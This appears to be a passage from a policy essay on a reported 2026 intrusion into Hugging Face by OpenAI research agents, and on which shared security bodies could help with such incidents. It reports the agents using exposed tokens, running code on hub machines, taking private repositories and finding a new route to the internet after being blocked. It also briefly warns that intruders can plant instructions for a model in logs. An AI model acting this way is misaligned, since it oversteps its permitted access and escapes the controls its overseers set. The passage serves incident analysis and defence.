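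It could have made the attack harder, though. The agents had found 14 users' working tokens in a public dataset on the hub. A hub can recognise its own tokens, so it can search public files for exposed ones and cancel them before an attacker finds them.

The first public notices were incomplete. Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to OpenAI's August report, agents also ran code on 41 of the hub's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) initially described the more capable of the two models involved as a pre-release model, then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. Publishing early was still right, because users could replace their tokens on 16 July instead of waiting for a complete account.

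Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) eleven days after the first notice. Fortune (2026) reports that the document is 23 pages long and that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish more of its side too. OpenAI did so in August, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings about the models' behaviour the same day. OpenAI still chose what to include in its own report, which identifies one affected outside service only as "Organization 1". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, notes that the company left some questions unanswered.

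Ordinary disclosure worked well for the flaws in JFrog's package server, Artifactory. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) links to release notes, available by 28 July, that list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. The new version fixed these flaws for everyone who installed it. But fixing individual flaws did not contain the agents. OpenAI had reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July and blocked the route that flaw opened, and within two days the agents had found another way to the internet.

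### Why the investigators used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face had to work out what an automated intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. The closed models it tried first were no use. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Analysts used GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

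Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which is fair. A provider could solve much of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI has such a programme but accepted Hugging Face into it only after the attack. Other organisations that rely on hosted models should apply before an incident. Even with verified access, using a hosted model would send stolen credentials outside the organisation, so an open model run in-house would still have an advantage.

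Few volunteers have the hardware to follow the hub's example. One commenter on Hugging Face's announcement asked whether a much smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, would be enough for people with less computing power. Another replied that four small Nvidia computers could run GLM-5.2 without costing "a fortune". A company might be able to afford that, but a hobbyist who maintains one library is unlikely to buy four computers for an emergency that may never happen. A foundation or hub could run a suitable model for small projects to use during an attack. Whoever runs it should not give it access to passwords or other systems, because an intruder can leave instructions for the model in the logs.

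### Organisations that could share the work

Several organisations already build shared safety tools or bring builders together:

| Organisation | Who takes part | Where the resources come from | What it has produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), founded 2020 | Companies and open-source developers | Mainly fees from member companies | Disclosure guides, a public database of malicious packages, a tool for signing models |
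| ROOST, founded 2025 | A nonprofit's staff, technology companies and outside contributors | Charitable foundations and companies, with $27 million for its first four years | Free moderation software and a community around open safety models |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, founded July 2026 | More than 120 members by early August | Members contribute software | A framework for testing and tracing agents, draft guidelines |
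| Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, held 2024 | More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists | Organised by Mozilla and Columbia University | A research agenda and a survey of existing and missing tools |

OpenSSF, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, has the most experience responding to attacks. Anyone can look up software packages that others have confirmed as malicious in its database. A similar database for model files could list each bad file's hash, the account that uploaded it and the sites where people have found copies. Hubs could then search for the file without waiting for a visitor to report it. They would need to agree only on the format of the entries.

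ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) focuses on detecting and reviewing harmful content. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in October 2025 that classify text according to a written policy. An ordinary classifier learns fixed categories during training, so changing the rules usually means retraining it. A moderator using gpt-oss-safeguard supplies the policy along with the text, and the model determines whether the text breaks it and can explain its answer. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) welcomes this but points out that OpenAI did not publish the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. Each community therefore still has to write its own rules.

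A hub could use these models to decide which reports its staff read first. Suppose it receives 300 reports a day, of which 30 are urgent. If the model correctly marks 27 of those as urgent and wrongly marks 27 others, staff can start with 54 reports, half of them urgent. They still have to read the other 246 soon, because three of those are urgent. The models work on text, so they can help with complaints, model cards and agent skills, but they can't find a backdoor in a file of weights.

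The Open Secure AI Alliance formed in direct response to the July attack. noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that it launched on 27 July with 37 organisations and used Hugging Face's trouble with closed models as its founding argument. The founders include Nvidia, Cisco, IBM, Hugging Face, Thinking Machines and the agent project OpenClaw (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that membership had passed 120 by 4 August, when the Alliance proposed a set of guidelines called SAFE.

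Membership of the Alliance probably requires little, since so many organisations joined in eight days. Its most concrete early contribution was NOOA, software from Nvidia. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes NOOA as an open framework that makes AI agents easier to test, trace and audit. Its records could help investigators establish what an agent did, provided that whoever ran the agent had already installed NOOA.

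NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says members will also fix and disclose vulnerabilities, building on work by OpenSSF and Akrites, another Linux Foundation initiative. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* promises to turn one organisation's discoveries into protections that everyone can use. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed something close to this on 17 July, when each had part of the evidence. But Cawley (2026) observes in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at the launch. An alert system limited to members would have left out OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack.

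The Columbia Convening was a meeting, so it had no permanent staff to respond to emergencies. It helped by identifying gaps, but others have to build and maintain the missing tools.

### Who pays and who decides

Large companies and charitable foundations pay for most of this. They can afford security engineers, and their products often depend on the same open-source software as everyone else's. But they may neglect work that mainly helps hobbyists, such as warning people who downloaded a compressed model from a stranger. Nvidia's conflict of interest as the hub's prospective owner also extends to the Alliance, which it helped to found. People from outside the company should therefore have meaningful influence over any advice the Alliance gives on which models are safe to host.

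Volunteers have some representation in these organisations. OpenSSF reserves a seat on its governing board for someone elected by the security community, and anyone can contribute to much of its technical work. OpenClaw, a large community project, is one of the Alliance's founders. But people who compress models under a username seldom have an employer who will pay for them to attend meetings, and these organisations may not include victims of misuse. Paying a few volunteers and victims' advocates for their time would cost little compared with the engineering.

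None of these organisations can compel a hub to remove a model or a laboratory to publish an incident report. Members could agree to expel a company that broke the rules, but it would keep its models, customers and hub accounts. Hubs have more power because they can close accounts. Foundations can still do a lot of good by supplying evidence that hubs trust. If OpenSSF's staff confirmed that a file was malicious, ten hubs could each remove it under their own rules without repeating the investigation.

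They could also pay people to be available at all hours. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, allowing for holidays and illness. At $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year, about 11% of ROOST's initial funding, which averages $6.75 million a year. Almost no volunteer project could afford that alone, but hubs and foundations could share the cost of one team that confirms reports for all of them.
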